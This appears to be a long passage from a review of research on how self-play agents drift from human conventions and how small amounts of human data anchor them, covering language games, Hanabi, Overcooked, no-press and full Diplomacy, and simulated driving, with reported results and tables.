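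Their experiments used the observations throughout self-play instead of only at the start. In one, ten simulated drivers on a grid learned to keep left in some training runs and right in others. Twenty observed actions, two for each driver, were enough to steer self-play to the same side as the observed drivers, though far too few to teach driving by imitation. In another game, the observations often led agents to a cooperative hunting strategy that ordinary self-play never found. The observations came from other trained agents, so these results concern fitting in with an existing convention, not specifically a human one.

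### Self-play also wears the examples away

In the image game, agents that first imitated the captions and then only played scored much worse on English than agents that kept alternating between imitation and self-play. Most rounds of self-play lowered the listener's accuracy on human captions, and the next round of imitation usually raised it above its earlier level. Lowe and colleagues interpret this as a search for a language that both agrees with the captions and succeeds at the task.

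Freezing the speaker during self-play, much as Facebook had frozen one of its bargaining agents, slightly improved the alternating schedule. The alternating schedules differed little, and the researchers doubted that they would rank the same way in other games.

A larger gain came from training 50 agents from different random starting points and then training a single listener to imitate them all. The behavior the agents share presumably comes mostly from the captions, while habits specific to individual agents partly cancel out.

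Continued imitation is not a permanent safeguard, as Lu and colleagues found when English eventually collapsed in the translation game.

### What later experiments added

*Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) reached conclusions consistent with those of Lowe and colleagues, but its agents did well without any special schedule. Lovering and Pavlick used simulated teachers to test how few lessons would be enough, and found that this depended on what the agents could retain from a lesson. When feedback showed only whether a choice was right, no amount of self-play made up for having few lessons.

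When the agents could store the teacher's messages and keep imitating them during self-play, a listener's accuracy on artificial objects with three attributes reached 54.6% after 10 lessons and 97.6% after 50. Guessing would give 20%. For everyday things such as pelicans and forks, described by 597 attributes, accuracy reached 78.7% after 200 lessons.

In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) returned to the image game and gave every method the same 5,000 human captions. Imitation alone produced captions with a BLEU score of 24.2 against human ones. Supervised self-play raised the score to 26.1, and their own method, which trains agents against a growing collection of earlier partners, raised it to 29.3. Replacing the alternation with a KL penalty towards the imitating speaker made little difference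 to their method's success in the game.

Training for reward therefore moved the speaker's wording closer to people's, the opposite of what happened in the translation games. This is probably because the speaker still had a lot to learn about describing pictures after training on 5,000 captions, and it learned some of that from the game. People also played 1,000 rounds as listeners and 400 as speakers. The researchers' agents came closer than the other methods to the success rate of two people playing together, so the improvement went beyond word overlap.

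### Invented languages as practice for human ones

Some evidence seems to favour self-play before human examples, the order that Lowe and colleagues found worse. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022), two agents played an image game with no human language. The trained speaker then described millions of photographs in its invented code. A new language model trained on those messages before learning a human language from two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia. Pretraining on two million tokens of the invented language lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6% across ten human languages, compared with no pretraining.

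The researchers also tested which features of the messages helped, using 15 million tokens of each kind. Lower perplexity is better:

| Text used before the human language | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |
| Messages about random numbers instead of images | 245 | 489 |
| Invented language, shuffled within each message | 211 | 383 |
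| Invented language | 198 | 375 |

Messages from an untrained speaker did harm, so the benefit depends on the agents having learned to communicate. Most of the benefit remains when the words in each message are shuffled, which suggests that word order contributes little. The benefit also levels off early. At two million tokens, the invented language was better preparation than Spanish Wikipedia, but increasing the amount to 30 million lowered perplexity by a further 2.4% for the invented language, compared with 23.8% for Spanish.

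This does not contradict the finding about order, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yao and colleagues compared learning an invented language first with no preparation, while Lowe and colleagues compared it with seeing the human examples first. Learning an invented language first can be better than no preparation but worse than starting with human examples.

The two experiments also carry over different things. Lowe and colleagues' agents kept their invented word meanings and had to unlearn them. *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned corpus transfer into a standard test that resets the model's representations of individual words before it sees any human language. The model can keep general ways of processing sequences, but it has no old word meanings to conflict with the human ones.

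Yao and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model to caption photographs in the invented language and then in English. They got better results when they kept only the part that processes the image for the English training than when they kept the whole model. With 5,000 English captions, training on the invented language first raised a standard caption score from 30.8 to 35.7, while training first on English captions from another source raised it to 48.0. With the full set of about 500,000 captions, all three versions scored within one point of each other.

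Invented languages have since improved on XferBench. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, searched more than a thousand settings of a simple signalling game for languages that score well on it. The best three beat every earlier invented language tested. They also beat Hindi, which scores unusually badly on this test, but remained well behind the other human languages. These three used around 1,000 distinct words, whereas most earlier experiments had stayed below 100. The test model has only about 60 million parameters. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) lists a rigorous comparison with ordinary synthetic data as work still to do.

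### Starting from a pretrained model

Lowe and colleagues did not include pretraining on large amounts of text in their experiments. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had mBART, a model pretrained on text in 25 languages, play an image game to improve its translation without learning from human translations. Before the game, they trained it on English captions. During the game, a KL penalty kept its messages close to ordinary text. Afterwards, they trained it with back-translation, in which a model translates real sentences and learns to recover the originals from its own translations.

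When the speaker received an English caption, the game raised the average BLEU score for Nepali from 3.60 to 4.14, a gain of 15% on translations that remained very poor. The gains were 5% for Chinese, 2% for Sinhala and almost nothing for German. When the speaker received only the image, the Sinhala score fell from 2.95 to 0.04. Downey and colleagues suspect that the image input was too unlike the encoded text the speaker needs for translation. Each score is the best of three runs, and results varied considerably between runs.

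This experiment follows the order that Lowe and colleagues recommend, with human text before and after the game, although it is sometimes grouped with corpus transfer as evidence for emergent communication. The researchers also tried moving some of the back-translation ahead of the game, and alternating the two. Each change lowered the German score by 2% to 3% and raised the Sinhala score by about 1%. The order of the later stages seems to matter much less once a model has learned its languages from people, although differences this small could be due to chance.

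Language models normally learn from human text before they train for reward, so developers already follow the better order. The ten-word example applies more directly to later corrections, when a developer uses a few human examples to repair a model whose usage has drifted. The examples can restore the words they contain but leave them in conflict with other words that drifted at the same time. A large model may extend the correction to related words, which a network that learns ten unconnected words cannot do, so the figure of 2.4 conflicts is not a forecast for large models.

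## Hanabi and Overcooked: agents trained by self-play meet human partners

Partners in a cooperative game often communicate through their moves, and a move with a private meaning can look like an ordinary one. Researchers have studied this mainly in the card game Hanabi and the video game Overcooked. Agents can learn to play both games very well with copies of themselves but still play badly with people.

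Self-play had already produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why this success need not carry over to cooperation. An opponent's blunders only help an agent that expects perfect play, but an agent that counts on its partner's best move can end up with the worst possible result if the partner does something else.

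### Two games, and two habits that people misread

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players work together to build one stack per colour in ascending order, and each card they add scores a point, up to 25. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding recovers a token, and a third failed play ends the game. Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings.

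Self-play agents do this too, but they invent the meanings. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted one colour to get its partner to discard their first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. A person would probably take it as information about the cards of that colour.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a counter. Each soup earns 20 points, and they deliver as many as they can in 400 time steps. One kitchen is a ring, and the cooks can go round it either way. For any given part of the task, self-play agents usually expected traffic in only one direction. People had no such preference, so the agent and the person kept colliding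 until the person gave way. The direction is a convention, like driving on the left, because either one works if both cooks follow it.

In another kitchen, which had two pots, the agents used only the top one. An agent would wait there for its human partner to collect a soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. This may not be a convention, since an agent that has never seen anyone use the bottom pot may not know what to do.

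### Training with an imitator of human play

Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable games from pairs of online workers in each of five kitchens. They split each kitchen's games in half and trained an imitator on each half. One imitator became a training partner. The other served as a human proxy, standing in for people, and the agents played with it only in tests.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far lower with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the first imitator. Three agents trained together as a population did similarly poorly. An agent trained for reward with the first imitator as its partner did much better, and its scores came closer to those of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

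The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitator outscored the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant, but smaller than it had been with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, for instance, a self-play agent that had collected a soup always took the same route to the counter, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy could not learn during a game, so tests with a fixed proxy can exaggerate how badly an agent will do with people, although the agent does better with people partly because they make up for its faults.

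The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the person was mainly testing or obstructing the agent. With those games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

In most kitchens, the successful agent started in self-play and switched gradually to the imitator. Agents that trained with a competent imitator from the start tended to let the imitator do all the work. Self-play before human data therefore helped here, whereas in the language games of Lowe and colleagues it worked better to start with human data. A likely reason is that the agent kept training for reward with its human-like partner instead of only copying examples, so it lost points when its habits clashed with the partner's.

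### Varied partners without human data

Another remedy is to train an agent with so many different partners that it can't rely on the habits of any one. Strouse and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). The method trains a set of self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at several stages, so the copies range from clumsy to skilled. A new agent then learns to play with all of these frozen copies. With human partners in Overcooked, the new agent scored higher than self-play agents and an agent trained with a model that imitated human play.

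However, separate training runs do not guarantee different conventions, so *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) trained each new pair of agents to score well together and badly with agents from earlier pairs. On its own, this training produces agents that sabotage games with unfamiliar partners. For example, a cook might put a plate in an odd place, where its training partner would pick it up, and ruin the game if the plate stayed there.

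The researchers prevented this by starting some games with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing, then switching without notice to a game in which only cooperation was rewarded. A cook could then no longer tell from the opening moves whether sabotage would be rewarded. An agent trained on the resulting set of conventions did better with human partners than self-play agents did, and its teams with people scored higher than pairs of humans.

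Some of these improvements come from exposing the learning agent to more situations, rather than from resolving a clash of conventions. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their imitator helped in this way, merely by behaving more randomly, but thought it unlikely. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler and colleagues found that too little exposure explains much of the trouble in the original kitchens. Separately trained agents worked together well once their training included positions that an unfamiliar partner might create. The researchers concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination. They built a version with randomness and with information that only one cook can see, in which practice in every position is not enough for agents to work together well.

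Varying the kitchens is another way to widen an agent's experience. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens during training, and also trained the agent to predict what would happen next. Seventy-three people then played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent scored highest, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play and the method of Sarkar and colleagues, even though those two agents had trained in the test kitchens and it had not.

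Training on varied layouts alone did not eliminate private conventions. In a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, a self-play agent trained on many layouts coped with new layouts but did worse with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

### Other-Play: averaging over relabellings

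Hu and colleagues tried to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming. They illustrate the problem with two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point. Two agents trained separately usually settle on different levers, so they score only 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out from the rules, and they are guaranteed 0.9 if both choose it.

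Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score of two players with strategies π₁ and π₂, and φ for a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 permutations of the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random permutation, redrawn each game. Suppose one agent learns to treat a red hint as an instruction to play its newest card. Its partner's "red" matches its own in only one game out of five, so the habit usually fails and training removes it. As in the signalling game, relabelling turns one perfect code into another, and Other-Play requires an agent to succeed with all the relabelled versions at once.

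This treatment does not remove a convention that is the same for every colour. For example, one trained agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which would puzzle a person just as much.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and compared their scores with themselves and with each other:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
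| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, plus predicting own cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have similar self-play scores, but their cross-play scores range from near zero to near perfect. The extra task in the last two rows is to predict whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. On its own, this task helped even more than relabelling, probably because it ties the agent's decisions to what the cards are.

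Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) calls this the best documented result with people at that time, but reports that human pairs on hanab.live averaged 17, possibly under different scoring rules.

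For this test, Hu and colleagues chose a published self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with others that differed from it only in their random starting point. It was not one of the agents that scored 2.52 in cross-play. Its low score with people shows that separately trained machines can develop closely matching habits that people don't share.

### Hanabi with a limited supply of human games

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for these remedies, using models that stand in for human Hanabi players. The researchers first trained models to imitate human play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where many players follow a published set of conventions. When the two-player imitators played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of games because they failed in positions that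 were rare in the data. The researchers then improved the imitators through self-play anchored to human play, an approach that others had used in the board game Diplomacy. This cut zero scores to 0.1% of games or less, but accuracy in predicting human moves fell by three to eight percentage points, to 63%.

Their anchor reverses the KL penalty described earlier, using KL(h ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ h), so it mainly penalises an agent for giving low probability to moves that people make. Without the anchor, self-play that started from an imitator produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both. Training on many human games first was not enough to preserve human conventions during self-play.

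Competitors receive only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and their agents then play 1,000 games with the hidden proxies. A game with three mistakes scores zero. The researchers' first results were:

| Method | Human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Trained for reward with an imitator | Small set | 19.4 | 11.9 |
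| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then anchored self-play | Small set | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Imitation only | Small set | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Trained for reward with an imitator | Full set | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| The human proxies themselves | Full set | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Off-Belief Learning did best in the two-player game with limited data. It trains agents in levels. The first level learns as if all earlier moves had been random, so it reads them only for their literal content. Each later level learns as if the previous level had made the earlier moves, which lets meanings build up predictably. The fourth level, shown in the table, is poor at predicting people's moves, but its play fits well with theirs.

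Human data helped most when used to train a partner for another agent. An agent trained for reward with an imitator scored 19.4 in the two-player game, although the imitator trained on the same small set of games scored only 2.1 when it played by itself. Using the full set, which had 54 times as many games, added 3.2 points. In the three-player game, 38 times as many games added 6.9 points. The full-set agent also had an advantage because its imitator learned from the same games as the proxies.

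Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked, despite training with 144 saved partners. Hanabi allows far more conventions, and 36 separate training runs may have produced few that resemble human ones. Other-Play's median score was 19, so its average hides very uneven results.

The language model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, averaged 5.4 in the two-player game, and 9.9 when its instructions described the players' conventions. That description is a form of human data that the other methods could not use, and it helped without any training. In the three-player game, the model scored slightly above 14 with or without the description, about as well as the best trained agent limited to the small set. These averages come from only 100 games, and current models are much stronger.

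All these scores measure play with proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the proxies and real people to future work.

### A few examples during self-play, and afterwards

Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers needed only 20 observed actions to settle on the same side of the road as an existing group. A small calculation shows why so few can be enough.

Suppose two drivers approach each other and score 1 point if both keep left or both keep right. The first keeps left with probability p and the second with probability q. The drivers they have observed keep left, so training adds a bonus c whenever a driver does the same. Increasing p then changes the first driver's expected total at a rate of

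2q − 1 + c.

At the start of self-play, q is about one half, so the rate is about c. Even a tiny bonus from the examples makes keeping left the better choice. Self-play then strengthens this preference. As one driver keeps left more often, the other gains more by doing the same, until both always keep left.

If self-play has already settled on the right, q is zero and the rate is c − 1. The bonus must now exceed the one point that the drivers earn by matching each other. With c = 0.1, neither driver will start to move left unless the other already does at least 45% of the time. Examples that would have decided the convention at the start therefore have no effect on the finished agents.

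A developer could stop self-play and train the finished agents only to imitate the examples. That would change what the agents do in the situations the examples cover, but 20 actions cover few situations, and drivers who keep left at some junctions and right at others do worse than drivers who always keep to one side. To change the whole habit, the developer would need either many more examples or a period of training with partners that keep left, much as Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with their imitator.

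The method also assumes that the observed group has settled on a consistent convention. People playing Overcooked are often slow or inconsistent, so Carroll and colleagues did not make this assumption. They used human games to model the partner and let the agent find its own best response.

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned an already trained Hanabi or Overcooked self-play agent on games between real people and then tested it with people. The closest is Yang, Carroll and Dragan's *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which used simulated people. The researchers trained an agent by self-play across a huge range of Overcooked kitchens, then fine-tuned it on 20 games in which a simulated person played with a copy of itself, and used another 20 games for testing.

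The self-play agent never paused, while the simulated person, like real people, waited in about 55% of time steps. Fine-tuning brought the agent's scores much closer to the simulated person's. A network trained from scratch on the same 20 games never delivered a soup when paired with itself. Updating only the last layer of the self-play network worked slightly better than updating all of it, which suggests that the network had already learned to represent most of what it needed during self-play.

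Yang and colleagues wanted a model of human play, and they used the fine-tuned agent to train others. Agents trained with it scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes only by a small margin. But the researchers note that self-play agents and people differed mainly in speed and hardly in strategy. Twenty games were enough to slow an expert down, but replacing one convention with another is much harder.

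### Finding individual conventions

Scores do not reveal individual conventions, so *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduces a more direct measure for Hanabi. Each card played is assigned the probability that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

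For example, suppose hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, and eight unseen cards fit the description. Only three are playable, a red 2 and two blue 4s, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. A player whose cards fail less often than these literal probabilities predict is probably getting extra information from the partner's choice of hints. The researchers prove that over many games the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates is zero if the deck is fairly shuffled, the partner's choices convey only their literal content, and players use only what they have seen in the game.

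In 425 games between people on hanab.live, 31.4% of the cards played should have failed judging only by the literal meaning of the hints, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26 percentage points. In a separate set of games between people and three rule-based agents, the gap for the people's plays was 16 points. It ranged from 6 points with an agent that didn't reason about intentions to 24 points with one that did so when both giving and interpreting hints.

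When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, the plays failed 22% of the time with human partners, compared with the 69% expected from the literal information in the hints. With rule-based agents, such plays failed 84% of the time, compared with an expected 72%. Some of the people playing with agents may have seen a signal where the agent sent none, although they were a different group from the hanab.live players, who follow taught conventions.

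Fukushima and Puphal used this measure to compare individual conventions in people and in five levels of Off-Belief Learning agents. They found that both people and agents treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. For cards played immediately after such a hint, the gap was 41 points for people and 40 for the fifth level. The agents developed this convention without learning from any human games, which may partly explain why Off-Belief Learning does well with human proxies.

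The agents almost entirely lacked another convention, called the finesse. When one player hints at a card, the other is meant to play a different card, whose position in the hand the convention fixes. In 193 such plays by humans, the literal probability of failure was 70%, but only 6% failed. For the fifth-level agents, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate was just 6 percentage points, and they rarely made such plays at all. They still averaged 24.2 points per game with each other, compared with 18.5 for the human pairs, so a high score does not require the finesse.

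The researchers also blocked conventions in the fifth-level agents without retraining them. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they often played it a turn later, and their average score fell by only two points. Blocking eight conventions one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. If a developer suppresses one unwanted convention, the agents may therefore convey the same meaning through another move.

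Imitation preserved some human conventions better than others. An imitator trained on 1,700 human games had a gap of 60 points for playing the newest card after a colour hint, about the same as the agents' gap. For plays that followed a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. Fukushima and Puphal attribute the loss to how rarely such plays occur in the training games.

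The choice of test partner could also explain this result. The imitator could not complete a successful game with itself, so the researchers paired it with a fifth-level agent. That agent rarely uses the finesse, so even an imitator that had learned the convention perfectly would have seen signals its partner did not intend. The study did not measure the official proxies of the Hanabi challenge, which learned from far more games. If those proxies also lack the finesse, an agent could score well with them and still misread some of the hints that experienced human players give.

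## Diplomacy: play learned from scratch and play anchored to human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, unlike Hanabi partners, who share a single score. Still, no player gets far without allies. The map has 34 supply centres. Each player starts with three or four and wins by holding 18. Every turn, the players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support a neighbouring unit's move, even if the neighbour belongs to another player. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. Much AI research uses no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and have to signal through their orders.

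In a game without a winner, a player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players therefore average one-seventh each, or 14.3%.

Self-play suits two-player contests like chess and Go because it can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. It also produced superhuman play without human data in six-player poker, which offers few chances to cooperate, so having many players does not by itself prevent self-play from working. In Diplomacy, allies have to coordinate, because a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies may be able to take either of two provinces, with either ally attacking and the other supporting. Each of these four arrangements works if both players expect it, but an agent that has learned one will fail with an ally who uses another.

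### An agent trained without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the map and rules but leaves nobody to ally with. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy, practiced against DORA as much as they wanted and then played 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Adjusted for lucky choices, its overall score was 78%.

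In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, looks one turn ahead using models trained on human games. The "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games, then improved through self-play.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
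| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

A lone SearchBot does terribly among DORAs, but a lone DORA also scores below average among SearchBots. If DORA were simply more skilled, it would have had the advantage in both cases. Two DORA runs trained with the same method each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play settles on one of several stable ways of playing, and that the one DORA found is very different from the human one. They also conclude that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full seven-player game.

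The human-start agent did far better among human-like opponents, but, as in Hanabi, learning from people first did not prevent later drift. With more self-play, its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. In those runs, the network trained on human games stayed fixed and proposed the moves to consider. When self-play could change that network too, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

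### How piKL weighs value against human habit

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that applies a human anchor while an agent is planning its move. It needs an anchor policy τ, which is a network trained to imitate human games and gives a probability to each action. In Diplomacy, an action is a full set of orders for a player's units. The method assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

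uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected value when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. This is the anchored objective from the opening section with λ in place of β, except that now every player has one and each player's value depends on what the others do. The algorithm therefore has to work out all the policies together. On each turn, it does the following:

1. Take up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation network.
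2. Draw one action for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each candidate action a, calculate Q(a), the average value it would have earned against the other players' draws so far. A second network estimates these values.
4. Update each policy. After many rounds, the probability of a becomes proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally play the average of all the policies along the way.

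Suppose a player has two actions. People choose one 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, but the rarer one is worth 0.1 more, given what the other players are doing. piKL starts from the human odds of 1 to 4 for the rarer action and multiplies them by exp(0.1/λ).

| λ | Probability of the rare, better action |
|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | 20% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 65% |
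| 0.01 | 99.98% |
| 0 (pure optimisation) | 100% |

When the value of an action depends on what an ally does, λ also affects which conventions are stable. Suppose two allies earn 1 point if they attack the same province and nothing otherwise, and people choose the northern province 80% of the time. If both allies plan with a λ above about 0.23, the only stable outcome is for both to favour the north, which they do more consistently than people (96% of the time at λ = 0.5). With a smaller λ, a private convention of attacking the south is also stable, because the penalty for departing from human play is too weak to make either ally switch while the other keeps attacking the south. Planning that starts from human play still ends up in the north, so a weak anchor can keep a pair on the human convention even when it is too weak to bring them back to it.

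In no-press Diplomacy, the agent with a λ of 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With a weaker anchor, a λ of 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planning with no anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

### The Diplodocus tournament

The anchor in piKL affects planning but not what an agent has already learned. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus using a form of piKL on every turn of self-play, with the anchor fixed throughout training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) did the same in Hanabi to stop the final policy from drifting away from human conventions.

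Diplodocus also uses different values of λ for itself and for others. When it predicts the other players, it draws λ from a range, usually 0.0001 to 0.1, to represent people who rely on habit to different degrees. Its own λ is 0.0001 after the opening turn. At that setting, an advantage of 0.001 in expected value multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000. Diplodocus therefore chooses its actions almost entirely by their expected value, and human habits affect its play mainly through its predictions of the other players.

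Sixty-two people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. They knew that one player was an AI but not which. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout self-play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of λ in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained for reward against imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
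| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength and starting positions. The scores have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so Diplodocus was clearly better than DORA, but its lead over BRBot could be chance. The researchers say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. DORA, which had beaten top players in one-on-one games, did about as well as an average participant.

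BRBot resembles the successful Overcooked agent of Carroll and colleagues, which also learned with an imitator of human play. The tournament therefore shows that human games help a lot, but not how much anchored self-play adds to training with a human proxy. The gap was much clearer against a pool of other agents, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of one point. However, five of the eight agents in the pool also planned with a human anchor, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

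Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. One complained that DORA attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness. Copies of DORA presumably do not hold grudges, so self-play would not have taught it to expect them. All three named a Diplodocus version as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

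### Cicero and the full game

When negotiation is allowed, an agent also has to keep its messages in human language. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, avoided language drift in their agent Cicero by never training its language model for reward. The model learned from internet text and then imitated 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. The self-play that trained Cicero's planning contained no conversations.

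The researchers tied the messages to the game through "intents", planned moves for the sender and the recipient. They had another model label each human message with the moves the two players would most likely make if the conversation ended there, then trained the language model to write messages that fit these labels. During a game, a piKL planner supplies the intents, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model received the game state but no intents.

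As with the reranker of Lazaridou and colleagues, reward can influence what the agent says without changing what its words mean. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as an AI. The design did narrow Cicero's use of language, because intents describe only moves and so gave the planner little control over questions, explanations or the strategic release of information.

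### Anchored self-play in simulated driving

Drivers also need to fit in with strangers, and a reward for arriving safely does not specify how. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave simulated road users 1 point for reaching a destination and took 1 away for a collision or for leaving the road. The agents trained for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. A KL penalty kept some of them close to a model trained to imitate recorded human driving. The KL divergence was computed in the same direction as in the penalty used in the Hanabi challenge.

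The researchers then put one trained car among recorded human traffic. Because recorded cars cannot react and may run into it from behind, they counted collisions that were the trained car's fault:

| Training | Human driving imitated | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
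| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation with further fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving brought nearly all the benefit. Without the anchor, the agents' behaviour kept moving away from the imitator's throughout training. But the agents' roads, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, about 125 hours of real traffic. With only ten scenes and the same half-hour anchor, the collision rate was 14%. The method therefore needs very little human driving to imitate, but a lot of data on where people drive.

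Much of the drift was in speed. Unanchored cars finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average and anchored cars in 6.4. The reward was worth slightly more the sooner it came, so fast driving had an advantage over slower conventions. Instead of anchoring, developers can write human norms into the reward, but GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system, needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

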